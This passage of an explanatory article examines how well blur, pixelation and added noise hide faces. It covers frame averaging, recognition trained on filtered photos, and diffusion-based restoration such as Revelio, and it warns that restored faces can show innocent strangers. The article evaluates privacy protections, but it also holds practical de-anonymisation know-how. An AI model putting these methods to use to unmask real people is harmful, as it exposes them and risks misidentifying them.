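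It also makes a far more important assumption, that the attacker has the exact original pictures. Another photograph of the same person, with different lighting and a different expression, may differ more from the published one than a photograph of a stranger does. The attacker then needs features that stay the same between photographs, and can get some of them by pixelating the noisy picture. Averaging a block of 16 × 16 pixels divides the noise by 16, so σ = 100 becomes about 6. The result is close to the 42-block mosaics from which McPherson and colleagues' network identified 96% of faces in a gallery of 40 people. Their mosaics had no leftover noise, so the score would probably be lower here. Adding the noise after pixelating, as in the DP-Pix method that Mahloujifar and colleagues tested, prevents this averaging because each block then holds only one noisy value.

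By the same arithmetic, noise works better for Rosberg and colleagues' purpose than for hiding a visible face. If the leftover traces of two people differed by only one grey level root-mean-square, the total distance would be about 101 instead of 2,030, and the best test would be wrong 31% of the time under noise with σ = 100.

People are poor judges of how much information a noisy picture contains, because they cannot add up 10,304 small differences by eye. *Privacy-Preserving Multimedia Mobile Cloud Computing Using Protective Perturbation* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which phone software uses a trained network to alter pictures until people see only a blur, while a classifier on a remote server still labels 91.44% of them correctly. Unlike random noise, this alteration is designed to preserve the information the classifier uses.

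### Cleaning up a single picture

The simplest denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. If m neighbouring pixels have the same true value, averaging them divides the noise by √m, so a 5 × 5 square reduces σ from 100 to 20. Where the true values differ, averaging also blurs the picture. Averaging the noisy row from the scanned page with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives 196, 142, 83, 92, 163, 216, 217 and 196, which is close to the blurred version of the clean row. Much of the noise has gone, but the darkest pixel of the stroke has faded from 40 to 83.

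Neural networks do much better because they learn which variations are likely to be part of a picture and which are likely to be noise. Anyone can make training examples by adding noise to clean photographs, and the network is then trained to recover the originals. *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to clean 200 photographs with noise at σ = 50. The winning entry reduced the typical error from 50 grey levels to about 8, and the last of the 20 finalists reduced it to about 11.5. Plain averaging would need about 38 pixels to lower the noise to 8, and would blur any detail finer than a 6 × 6 pixel square.

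The teams knew σ and could train for it. An attacker can usually measure it, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) explains for noise on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With n noisy copies of the same d numbers, the typical relative error of the estimate of σ² is

√(2 ÷ (d × (n − 1)))

For two noisy copies of a 92 × 112 picture, that is 1.4%. Keeping the strength of the noise secret therefore protects very little.

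An attacker can train a denoiser without any clean pictures. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one such method in *Ditch the Denoiser*. It makes two smaller pictures from neighbouring pixels of one noisy picture and trains a network to predict one from the other. The noise in the two is independent, so the network can only learn to predict the underlying picture. In *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), each participant sends noisy copies of its training data to a server, which uses them to train a denoiser that all participants share.

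That denoiser is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Diffusion models learn to remove exactly this noise. In training, the software mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜ × x₀ + σₜ × ε

The numbers αₜ and σₜ set how much of the picture and how much noise go into the mixture at step t, and in the standard version their squares add up to 1. The network sees xₜ and predicts ε. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the picture:

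x₀ ≈ (xₜ − σₜ × predicted ε) ÷ αₜ

A photograph with added noise fits this formula after rescaling. If black is −1 and white is 1, a σ of 100 grey levels becomes 0.78. Multiplying the noisy photograph by 0.79 gives the mixture with αₜ = 0.79 and σₜ = 0.62. The model can start from that step and work back to a clean picture. The match is less exact if the noisy pixel values have been clipped to the range 0 to 255. More of the detail in the result comes from the model's prior, and less from the photograph, as the noise gets stronger.

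### Averaging noisy copies

An attacker who has several noisy copies of a picture can average them to reduce the noise without blurring anything. Each pixel has the same true value in every copy, so averaging n copies leaves the picture unchanged and divides the noise by √n. Averaging 25 copies reduces σ from 100 to 20, the level at which the stroke in the scanned row was still clearly visible. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024), a study of attacks that reconstruct training data, gives the same rule: T noisy releases of the same data are as revealing as one release with noise variance σ² ÷ T.

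A fixed camera pointed at a still subject produces 25 copies in less than a second. If the subject moves, the attacker first has to line up the frames, as in the attacks on pixelated video. An app that adds fresh noise each time someone sends a picture to a remote model gives the model's operator another copy with each upload.

Ma and colleagues add fresh noise to every frame, but they tested only attackers who look at a single frame. With noise over the whole frame, the main matching program they tested found the right place 8% of the time at σ = 8 and 36% of the time at σ = 4. If the camera kept still, averaging four frames would reduce the noise from σ = 8 to σ = 4.

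Averaging video frames can also remove much of the effect of perturbations that are not Gaussian noise. *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery* (Passananti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on tools that alter artwork slightly so that image generators cannot learn to imitate its style. The alterations are calculated patterns with a random element, so they differ from frame to frame. When the researchers protected each frame separately, 64.3% of the people they surveyed judged the imitations unsuccessful. After an attacker averaged about five similar frames, leaving out parts that had moved, the figure was 23.8%, close to the 17.7% for unprotected videos.

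Using one fixed pattern for the whole video prevents this, because averaging identical noise does not reduce it. Passananti and colleagues found that a reused pattern resisted averaging but protected less well after small movements. They restored the score to 64.5% by keeping the pattern similar within each scene and adjusting it when the picture changed.

Ordinary noise in a fixed pattern has a worse weakness when something moves. The subject from the pixelation example is four pixels wide, with values 10, 50, 200 and 90 on a black background. If it moves one pixel to the right between two frames with the same noise, subtracting the second frame from the first cancels the noise completely and leaves 10, 40, 150, −110 and −90. The running total of those numbers is 10, 50, 200, 90 and 0, which is the subject followed by the background. Stronger noise would help only through clipping, which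 would damage some of the values.

A fixed pattern also fails if the attacker has the clean original of any one frame or picture, because subtracting it from the noisy version reveals the pattern used in all the others. Noise that seems to change with each picture can be predictable too, because software usually generates it from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same program and seed can reproduce the noise and subtract it. Ma and colleagues publish their seeds, 1234, 1235 and 1236, so that others can repeat their experiments. A publisher using noise for privacy would have to keep the seed secret and make it impossible to guess.

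### Software that has learned to expect noise

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that noise gives partial protection against the recognition software people actually use. They tested 12 places against a gallery of 48, and their main program matched 67% of clear frames to the right place. Noise over the whole frame at σ = 8 reduced this to 8%, or one place in twelve, while a background blur that damaged the picture about as much left it at 50%. However, the right place was still among the program's first five guesses 61% of the time, against about 10% for random guessing. Their main method, which confines the noise to the revealing parts of the background, also gave uneven protection. In a larger test with 50 places, one of the eight programs did better on the noisy frames than on the clear ones.

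Noise can also fail against software not specially prepared for it. In *Hiding Among Your Neighbors*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a face-recognition program to measure the distance between original and noisy faces. At σ = 30 the average distance was 0.29, and the program counts anything below 0.5 as the same person. A separate face-detection program found a face in only 28% of the noisy pictures, but an attacker can mark the face by hand.

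Software trained on noisy pictures does better still. Lu and colleagues measured how often a network sorted photographs into the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Without noise, the network was right 79.0% of the time.

| Training method | Accuracy at σ = 100 | Accuracy at σ = 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on noisy pictures | 70.7% | 51.0% |
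| On denoised pictures first, then on noisy ones | 72.1% | 55.8% |
| On denoised pictures only, with test pictures also denoised | 73.1% | 57.2% |

The researchers write that at σ = 255 many of the pictures are virtually unrecognisable to the naked eye, yet the network still classified more than half of all the pictures correctly. They added the noise before shrinking the pictures for the network. Shrinking a picture averages away some of the noise, and an attacker could do this too.

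Naming a kind of object is easier than naming a person, but Lu and colleagues also tested whether the network could find other photographs of the same Paris landmark. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, the best training method at each noise level scored 41 at σ = 50, 40 at σ = 100 and 34 at σ = 255. These noise levels are all far above the σ of 8 at which Ma and colleagues' main program failed on a similar task.

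An attacker with clean pictures has a further advantage. In a small experiment on handwritten digits with noise at σ = 102, a simple network trained only on noisy digits classified 65% of new noisy ones correctly. A network trained first on clean digits and then on noisy ones classified 83% correctly, and one that used only clean digits throughout reached 91%.

Longer training also helps. On a smaller set of 100 categories at σ = 255, the network trained directly on noisy pictures was right 36% of the time after 200 passes through the data and 57% after 1,000.

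## Identifying people without restoring the picture

The networks that could still classify photographs under very strong noise had been trained on noisy photographs. An attacker can likewise train software on pixelated or blurred faces and identify people without having to reconstruct the hidden pixels.

The attacker filters clear, labelled photographs of the people who might be in the published picture and trains a neural network to match the results to the names. For each photograph, the network calculates a score z for every person on the list and turns the scores into probabilities:

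P(person k) = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's scores for each person are converted into probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three people become 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the right name. The network ends up relying on features that survive the filter, differ between people and stay similar across photographs of the same person. The attacker does not need to know what those features are. After training, the attacker runs the network on the published picture and takes the name with the highest probability.

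The idea predates the networks that now carry it out. In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Face Images* (2005), Newton, Sweeney and Malin distinguished two ways to use a face-recognition program. In naive recognition, the program searches for an altered face among clear ones. In parrot recognition, the attacker first alters the known faces in the same way. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) reports that parrot recognition did much better. It resembles the guess-and-compare attack on pixelated text, but the program has to tolerate differences in lighting and expression.

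Newton's team reached a 99% recognition rate. But McPherson and colleagues point out that the alterations covered only a small rectangle over the eyes and the top of the nose, leaving most of the face visible.

### From 40 faces to 530 celebrities

In 2016, McPherson and colleagues showed that a simple neural network could identify people when the filter covered the whole picture. They used two collections of faces. The smaller has ten portraits of each of 40 people, with varied lighting and expressions, and with glasses in some. They trained the network on eight portraits of each person and tested it on the other two.

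The larger collection has 66,033 pictures of 530 celebrities from online articles. The researchers cropped each picture to the face, scaled it to 224 × 224 pixels, and kept ten pictures of each celebrity for testing. They also ran the attack on handwritten digits and on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, all 32 × 32 pixels.

| Pictures | Random guessing | Unfiltered | b = 4 | b = 8 | b = 16 | Blocks left at b = 16 |
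|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 2.5% | 95.00% | 96.25% | 95.00% | 96.25% | 6 × 7 |
| Faces of 530 celebrities | 0.19% | 75.49% | 69.91% | 65.25% | 57.56% | 14 × 14 |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 98.71% | 96.17% | 83.42% | 52.13% | 2 × 2 |
| Small object photographs | 10% | 89.57% | 70.21% | 53.95% | 31.81% | 2 × 2 |

With 40 people, pixelation made no measurable difference to identification. The network correctly identified 77 of the 80 test portraits under the coarsest mosaic and 76 without any filter. With only 80 portraits, the true accuracy under that mosaic could be from about 90% to 99%.

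The celebrity test is more informative about real use. The coarsest mosaic lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the network still did about 300 times better than random guessing. The right name was among its first five guesses 72% of the time. The researchers divided the pictures at random, so some test pictures may come from the same event as training pictures, which would make them easier to identify. But the network was weak by later standards and failed on a quarter of the unfiltered faces.

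The coarsest mosaic reduced each picture of a digit or object to four averages, which were enough to identify half of the handwritten digits correctly.

The network correctly named 57.75% of the YouTube-blurred faces on its first guess, and the right person was among its first five guesses for 85.75%. The researchers write that they were "at a complete loss" when they tried to identify the blurred faces by eye. The test used five frames from each of the 80 portraits, so its 400 pictures are far from independent. The blurred faces were harder to name than the pixelated ones, but this does not show that blur protects better, because the researchers did not know how wide YouTube's blur was.

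### The dispute over coarse mosaics

Mahloujifar and colleagues object that the earlier recognition tests used small, somewhat artificial datasets with few possible answers and fairly fine pixelation. They repeated the attack by training a classifier on filtered, correctly labeled pictures of handwritten digits and of the more varied house numbers from Google Street View.

| Filter | Handwritten digits | House-number digits |
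|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, small radius | 97.6% | 84% |
| Gaussian blur, large radius | 95.8% | 72% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks per picture | 83.5% | 55.1% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 blocks per picture | 51.2% | 23.8% |
| Pixelation, one block per picture | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Blur gave little protection on either set. On handwritten digits, even the larger radius lowered the attack's accuracy by only about three percentage points compared with clear pictures. The attack worked far better on these digits than reversing the blur first, after which a program trained on clear digits read only 58.8% correctly.

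The scores for pixelation need a different baseline from the 10% of random guessing. When the whole picture is reduced to one block, only its average brightness remains, yet the classifier scored 19.6% on house numbers, probably by always answering with the most common digit. Using four blocks raised the score by only about four percentage points. The handwritten digits revealed more, partly because a 1 takes less ink than a 0, so even the average brightness narrows down the answer.

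These results support the claim that a coarse mosaic protects a varied set of pictures better than a uniform one. But the objection to the 2016 tests is only partly fair. On handwritten digits, McPherson and colleagues used the same two grids and got nearly the same scores. Their celebrity mosaics were fine-grained, at 14 blocks across, but their mosaics of the 40 people were only six blocks wide.

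Mahloujifar and colleagues did not test faces, so their digit scores don't show how well a 4 × 4 grid of blocks would hide a face. If each block's average gives about half a bit about identity, as in the rough estimate for the 42-block portraits, 16 independent averages give 8 bits. That could distinguish at most about 256 people, far too few for a city but possibly enough for a short list of suspects.

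### Testing with attackers who adapt

Many evaluations of face-hiding methods still test against an attacker who has not prepared for the filter. Hanisch and colleagues surveyed 49 papers on hiding identity in faces, voices, gait and other personal traits. Only eight trained the recognition software on altered data, and only 12 tried more than one recognition system.

*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) tests its noisy mosaics with ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition model, and a gallery of clear photographs. ArcFace identified 89% of the unprotected faces and far fewer of the protected ones. The paper calls this a "strong adversary", but the model, again, had not been trained on protected faces.

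Hanisch and colleagues illustrate the problem with a method that cuts every face into blocks and shuffles them in the same order. Ordinary software would fail completely, but anyone who worked out the order could put the face back together.

They then measured how much adaptation matters, using 8 to 20 photographs of each of 1,000 celebrities. Each face was 224 pixels wide, and the Gaussian blur had a window of 101 pixels. If the software set σ by the OpenCV rule, σ was about 15.5 pixels, which leaves roughly as much detail as a mosaic 15 blocks across. Three quarters of each person's photographs served as the gallery and the rest as the test set.

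Ready-made recognition models identified fewer than 30% of the blurred faces, even with blurred photographs in the gallery. The researchers then trained an ArcFace model from scratch on blurred faces of 9,000 other people. It identified more than 60% of the blurred faces, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

This version of the attack also needs far fewer pictures of the target. The 2016 networks had one output per person and were trained on many labelled pictures of those people. ArcFace compares faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of names, so an attacker can train it on strangers from a public dataset and then add a new person with a few pictures.

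The model that identifies people best in clear photographs may not be the best at identifying them in filtered ones. Eigenfaces, an old statistical method, was the worst of those tested on clear pictures but beat most of the ready-made neural networks on blurred ones. A publisher who tests a filter against only one leading recognition service could therefore overestimate how well the filter protects people.

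### Blurred faces of 854 people

Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues, in *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, ran the attack on photographs of 854 celebrities. They scaled the faces to 64 × 64 pixels and blurred them with σ = 5, which leaves about as much detail as a mosaic 13 blocks across. They trained a classifier on 55 blurred photographs of each person and kept five for the test.

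The classifier re-identified 692 of the 854 people, or 81%. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the classifier named them correctly in at least two of five test photographs, so 81% is not the accuracy for a single picture. If the five results were independent, a classifier that was right half of the time would produce the same figure. The criterion is still reasonable for an attacker who has several blurred pictures of the same person, because wrong guesses are scattered over hundreds of names and seldom agree.

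An accuracy of about 50% per picture is consistent with the other experiments at a similar level of detail. McPherson and colleagues reached 57.56% with 530 celebrities and 14 blocks across, and Hanisch and colleagues reached more than 60% with 1,000 people and a blur equivalent to about 15 blocks across.

Tekli and colleagues also tried using one network to restore the faces and another, trained on clear photographs, to identify them. This re-identified only 135 people. The restored faces were not similar enough to real ones for the second network to identify more, and the researchers expect that training it on altered pictures too would help.

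Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) found the opposite in *Fantômas*. They trained a network to undo each of 15 methods of hiding faces, and at least partly reversed 11 of them. For Gaussian blur, ready-made recognition models identified more people when the faces were restored first than when the models used a gallery of blurred photographs. The two results are compatible because the ready-made models had learned from clear faces, while Tekli's classifier had learned from blurred ones. Restoration helps software that cannot be retrained, such as a commercial recognition service.

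The later *SEBA* (2024), a software package for such evaluations, can test recognition both directly on altered pictures and after restoring them. In its trial run on 100 people, blur hid identity better than a black bar over the eyes against direct recognition, but worse when the pictures were restored first. The strongest settings brought recognition below 40%, and in some cases below 30%, while random guessing would have been right 1% of the time. At weaker settings, recognition was almost as accurate as on clear photographs.

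### When the attacker does not know the setting

An attacker might know that a face is blurred but not how strongly. Tekli and colleagues simulated this with 100 people and seven blur widths, which ranged from σ = 3.2 to 8.6 pixels under the rule that gave σ = 5 in their main test. They trained a separate classifier at each of five widths and tested each one on all seven versions of the test pictures.

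A classifier trained only at the strongest blur was right 36% of the time on average. Adding clear photographs to its training raised this to 46%, with most of the gain on lightly blurred targets. Accuracy fell steadily when the target was blurrier than the training pictures. Training at a medium blur, with σ of about 5.9, worked best overall. An attacker could also train one network on all the blur widths.

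Hanisch and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of altered and clear pictures often worked as well as training on altered pictures alone. For a method that replaces random pixels with grey, training on 75% altered pictures worked better than training on 100%, perhaps because the network learned from the clear ones what faces look like.

Recognizing a lightly blurred face takes very little preparation. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) measured how much blur lowered the match between two pictures of the same person in AdaFace, another modern recognition model. A blur of σ = 4.6 pixels had about the same effect as sunglasses, or as shrinking the picture to 37 × 37 pixels. Blur and sunglasses together had nearly twice the effect of either alone. This model had only clear photographs to compare with, and a picture 37 pixels across keeps much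 more detail than the 13 to 15 blocks in the retraining experiments.

### The size of the gallery

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how fast accuracy falls as the gallery grows. Suppose each wrong candidate has the same independent chance q of scoring higher than the right one. In a gallery of N people, the attacker is then right with probability

(1 − q)^(N − 1)

An accuracy of 60% among 1,000 people corresponds to a q of about 1 in 2,000. By this formula, the same software would be right 99% of the time among twelve suspects and less than 1% of the time among 10,000 people.

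Real results change less sharply, because some pictures are easy to identify and others are nearly impossible. When Hanisch and colleagues searched smaller random groups, accuracy on blurred faces rose gradually towards accuracy on clear ones. Tekli and colleagues gave their attacker a list of 100 of the 854 people, and it re-identified 81 of them, the same share as with the full list. The full list allowed more mistakes, but it also gave the attacker more than eight times as many blurred faces to learn from.

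None of these experiments searched more than 1,000 people, so they are most relevant to a school, a company, a protest group or a gang. Hanisch and colleagues argue that researchers have tested hiding methods on the wrong kind of gallery. The researchers used large, difficult face collections from recognition research, which are a fair test of a recogniser but make it easier for a filter to hide people.

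Recognition accuracy also depends on which people are tested. When Hanisch and colleagues selected groups whose faces were easiest to tell apart, accuracy on blurred faces in the larger groups rose from around 60% to around 80%. An average score can therefore hide how little a filter protects people with unusual faces.

Publishers also control part of what the attacker knows. Tekli and colleagues recommend keeping secret who appears in a dataset and which filter was used on it. Publishing the participants' names beside the blurred pictures gives the attacker a list of candidates to match against. So does a team page on a company's website, if the pictures were taken in the company's offices.

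### Clothes, bodies and places

The experiments so far tried to get a name from the filtered pixels. The rest of the picture can be more useful.

In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Oh, Benenson and colleagues studied social media photographs in which only the faces were obscured. McPherson and colleagues describe how the system used the visible body and surroundings to connect pictures of the same person. If an album contains a clear picture of a man in a red jacket and another of him at the same party, in the same jacket but with his face blurred, the system can use the first to identify him in the second. Replacing the blur with a black box would not prevent this.

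Clothes are a weaker clue when photographs were taken on different days. McPherson and colleagues report 18% higher accuracy on their YouTube-blurred portraits than Oh's team had on blurred faces across different events, using each picture on its own. The two tests used different people and kinds of photograph, so the comparison is loose.

Person re-identification software matches a person seen by one surveillance camera to the same person seen by another. It leads to a name only if somebody has already named one of the pictures. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that blurring faces made such software only slightly less accurate. On a subset of the pictures, a program that looked at the whole body did better than a face-recognition program, and slightly better than the two combined. Many faces in that footage were partly covered, which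 made it a poor test of face recognition but a realistic one for street cameras.

Part of this success may come from clothes. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) notes that an earlier study also found that blurring faces did little harm to identification, but that people never changed their clothes in five of its six datasets. An unchanged coat could make up for the missing face in those tests. A fair test of identifying people in photographs published months after the known ones needs to show them in different clothes.

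The background can mislead an attacker as well. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) sets out a test for whether software matches the person or the scene. For each picture, the researchers prepare one of the same person in a different place and different clothes, and another of the same scene with somebody else's face swapped in. They blur the faces in all three equally, with σ from 0 to 8 pixels, and count how often the software rates the original as closer to the same-scene picture than to the same-person picture. If that share rises with the blur, the software is relying more on the surroundings. It would then be good at finding where a picture was taken, but could misidentify another person who had stood in the same spot.

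With general-purpose AI models, an attacker can now use these clues without training anything. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), a model that accepts images and text receives a picture of one person and several numbered candidates found by a matching system. It follows a short written instruction to rank the candidates by body shape, build, skin tone, gender and apparent age, and to use clothing only as a last resort. An attacker could use the same kind of ranking to choose among the five names that a classifier produces from a blurred face. In the celebrity test, the right name was among the first five for 72% of the pictures under the coarsest mosaic, so even a modest clue about height or age would raise the share of correct first guesses.

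Objects can identify someone more directly than the body does. *VeilLens* (2026), a system that looks for private details in pictures, lists ID badges, company logos, house numbers and hospital wristbands among its examples. A house number can narrow the gallery to one family, and a logo to the staff of one firm. The system describes a neutral replacement for each object, such as a blank badge or a plain wristband, for an image generator to paint in its place.

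Other tools replace the people in a picture with generated ones. The tool in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes each person's pose, clothing and action in words, changes the colours of the clothes at random, and generates a new person in the same pose. This removes clues such as a red jacket that would link two pictures of the same person. A filter over the face leaves those clues visible.

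*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes a method that slightly alters only the face, to try to stop recognition software while letting friends recognise the person, partly from hair, clothes and build. That suits holiday photographs, but not a newspaper picture of an informant.

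## AI restoration of obscured faces

Recognising a face from its blocks gives an attacker a name but no picture. AI image tools can turn a blurred or pixelated face into a sharp one, including eyelashes and skin texture that the filter had erased. They generate most of the missing detail from patterns learned from their training photographs, whereas reversing a light blur recovers real pixels by calculation and combining video frames adds measurements.

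### How the software chooses a face

Many different faces produce the same mosaic. Bayes' rule describes how a generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic pictures, should rank them:

P(face | mosaic) ∝ P(mosaic | face) × P(face)

P(mosaic | face) is the probability that a given face would produce the published blocks. Pixelation involves no randomness, so this is 1 for every face that matches the blocks and 0 for all others. P(face) is the prior, or roughly how common such faces were in the training data. The relative probabilities of the matching faces therefore depend only on the prior.

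PULSE, which researchers at Duke University published in 2020, carried out this choice as a search. It used a face generator, a network H that turns a list of random numbers z into a portrait of somebody who does not exist, and looked for

z* = the list z that makes ‖y − D(H(z))‖ smallest

Here y is the coarse picture and D shrinks a portrait by averaging blocks of pixels. Like the search that Mahloujifar and colleagues used against blur, this search starts at random and reduces the mismatch step by step, but it adjusts the generator's numbers instead of the pixels, so every guess is a realistic face. It could turn a 16 × 16 pixel picture into a 1,024 × 1,024 one, replacing each original value with 4,096 new ones. Different starting numbers produce faces of different people, which all shrink to nearly the same coarse picture.

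In June 2020, users found that PULSE turned a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man. The search had worked as designed, because the white man's face shrinks to almost the same blocks. Viewers recognised Obama because they had seen his face many times, while the generator had learned only what faces generally look like. A dark block can come from dark skin or from a pale face in shadow, and the generator's prior made the pale face more likely. The portrait was therefore worse evidence of who was in the picture than the blocks.

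Training collections can be very lopsided. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, merged four large face collections and removed poor pictures and duplicates. In the 8.7 million pictures that remained, the largest ethnic group had 53 times as many as the smallest. A restorer trained on that pool would favour the largest group by 53 to 10, or about five to one, even if a face in the smallest group were ten times as likely as one in the largest to produce the blocks it was given. Wei and colleagues reduced the imbalance to 2.3 to 1 for their test set. At that ratio, a restorer given the same blocks would favour the smallest group by about four to one.

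### Restoration with diffusion models

Many later restorers use diffusion models, which start from pure random noise instead of a noisy photograph. To restore a particular face, the software either gives the network the obscured picture at every step or repeatedly corrects the unfinished image so that obscuring it would reproduce the published picture. Stronger correction keeps the result closer to the published picture, with less invented detail, but can leave the face less sharp. Different starting noise can again produce a different face.

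These restorers can work without being given the exact filter. *DynFaceRestore* (2025) describes a model trained on FFHQ, a public collection of 70,000 portraits. For each training example, the software blurred a portrait with a σ of up to 15 pixels, shrank it by a factor of up to 32, added noise and compressed it as a JPEG. It drew all the settings at random, so the model learned to reverse the whole range of them.

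Researchers also apply such methods to surveillance pictures. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) deals with faces whose eyes are less than 30 pixels apart. One network removes noise and blur, and a second adds fine detail in three steps. The paper calls this added detail hallucination, but describes the second stage as constrained by the face's geometry and identity. The first network's output guides that stage, but it is computed from the same poor picture, so it cannot supply a distinguishing feature that the camera never recorded.

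*HDRFace* (2026) describes where a recent restorer fails. In some test pictures, the damage had already removed the features that identified the person, so even a strong prior could not determine which face was right. In another, the identity mostly survived, but the model could still invent or over-sharpen the fringe, the corners of the eyes, the teeth and the earrings, which can be the details a witness remembers.

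### The right person, a stranger or an average

A restorer can return the right person's face, a convincing stranger's, or a blend of all the faces that fit the obscured image. Networks produce the blend when they are trained to minimize squared pixel error. In the scanned row, the first block held the values 200, 180, 40 and 60. Its mirror image, 60, 40, 180 and 200, has the same average of 120. If the two are equally likely, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between them, at 130, 110, 110 and 130. Its squared error is 4,900 per pixel whichever one is correct. Picking one of the two at random gives an error of zero half the time and 19,600 the other half, or 9,800 on average. The nearly flat row therefore has half the expected error of a sharp guess, although it contains no stroke.

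A restoration model trained to minimize pixel error blends the faces that could match the obscured image, which produces smooth, generic features. A diffusion model instead produces one sharp candidate, which may be the wrong person. Scoring by pixel error therefore favors the blended face, and scoring by sharpness favors the diffusion model's face, but neither measures whether the restored face belongs to the right person.

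A better test takes the lists of numbers that recognition software calculates for the original and the restored face, u and v, and compares them:

similarity = Σ uᵢvᵢ ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. *Face2Scene* (2026) uses this test, with ArcFace as the recogniser, to compare restored faces with true ones. In its experiments, two systems trained on the same data scored about the same on artificial pictures made from celebrity photographs but differed noticeably on real ones with more varied people and scenes, so the choice of test pictures matters.

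Tekli and colleagues evaluate the clear, obscured and restored versions of each face. This separates the likeness that restoration recovered from the likeness that the filter had left in place. Relying on a single recogniser can also be misleading, especially if the restorer's designers used it in training. Wei and colleagues, who apply the test to methods for hiding faces, average the results from three recognisers because some methods are designed to fool one of them.

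Face restoration contests that use real photographs often have no clear original to compare the results with. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (2026) compares the restored face with the damaged input instead. The required similarity is 0.3 for two of the picture sets, 0.5 for one and 0.6 for two others, and the organisers rank the teams on image quality. This check can catch a result that has drifted far from the input, but not a stranger's face that fits the damaged picture as well as the real person's does, and a requirement as low as 0.3 makes it easy for such a face to pass.

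### Restoration with a database of known people

An attacker who has photographs of the people a blurred face might belong to can do more than *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) assumed. The paper argued that sharpening software would only invent a plausible face and could not reveal the real one behind a strong Gaussian blur. It also noted that Google had blurred Street View faces since 2009 without a major deblurring incident.

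Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, built a system called Revelio around a reference database of 28,000 face pictures. It works in stages:

1. The researchers blur the database pictures and train a diffusion model to turn each blurred picture back into the clear one.
2. The model makes a first restoration of the target's blurred face.
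3. A matching program searches the database for the person most like that first restoration.
4. The software retrains the restorer on that person's photographs.
5. The retrained model restores the blurred face again.

Step 3 found the right person 95.9% of the time under the heavier of two blurs. The test pictures were not in the database, but other photographs of the same people were. The researchers rely on diffusion models' tendency to memorise, so a model that has seen other photographs of someone can reproduce that person's features.

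The heavier blur had a window of 81 pixels, which gives a σ of 12.5 pixels under the OpenCV library's rule, compared with 5.9 for the lighter blur. At that σ, a face 256 pixels wide would keep about as much detail as a mosaic 20 blocks across, and a face 128 pixels wide about as much as a mosaic 10 blocks across. Earlier restorers were used on lighter blur. The one that Todt and colleagues tested was originally used on blur with a window of only 29 pixels, and it did poorly at 81 pixels even after retraining.

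Tekli and colleagues' attack, which restored faces and then tried to recognise them, identified only 16% of people, compared with 95.9% for Zhai and colleagues. The two experiments used different faces, blurs and scoring rules, so the gap does not measure progress. One likely reason for it is that Zhai and colleagues trained the restorer on the people it would have to identify. Their result therefore applies to an attacker that already holds the target's photographs, such as a social network or a government.

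Hiding the blur settings from the attacker did little to protect the target. Revelio estimated the width of the blur window to within one pixel on average and still worked when the estimate was off by up to six pixels, which changes σ by only 0.9. Compressing the blurred picture weakened the basic attack, but an attacker who adapted to the compression regained most of the lost performance. Zhai and colleagues reported their findings to OpenCV, PyTorch, Adobe, Apple and the US Federal Trade Commission.

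When the target is not in the database, the system is meant to detect this and build the face from similar-looking people instead. The researchers report little loss of quality. They suggest friends might recognise the published result, or police could use it like a sketch. But a face built from lookalikes can be sharp and still resemble them more than the target.

### What a suspect's photograph does to the result

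In Revelio, the evidence about identity comes from step 3. The final portrait in step 5 resembles the matched person partly because the software has just learned from that person's photographs. A correct match adds real details to the portrait, such as the shape of the nose, but a wrong match produces a clear picture of an innocent person.

Other restoration methods accept reference photographs. Zhai, Wang and colleagues' *Revelio*, the published version of the attack, notes that these methods assume someone has already found photographs of the right person. An investigator who supplies a suspect's photograph makes the same assumption. The heavier the blur, the more of the restored face comes from that photograph, so comparing the result with the suspect partly compares the photograph with itself.

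A fairer procedure would restore the face several times, using photographs of the suspect in one run and of similar-looking people in the others, then blur each result and measure how closely it matches the published picture. If the suspect's version fits no better than the others, the published picture gives no reason to pick the suspect over the other people. Even a clearly better fit would need to be treated with caution, since lighting and pose also affect the match.

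### Public requests to "unblur" real people

Most people who try restoration have no database, so they ask a chatbot. In September 2025, the FBI released two blurry photographs of a person of interest in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Peters (2025) reported in The Verge that users of the social network X replied almost immediately with sharpened versions, some apparently made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot, and others with tools like ChatGPT.

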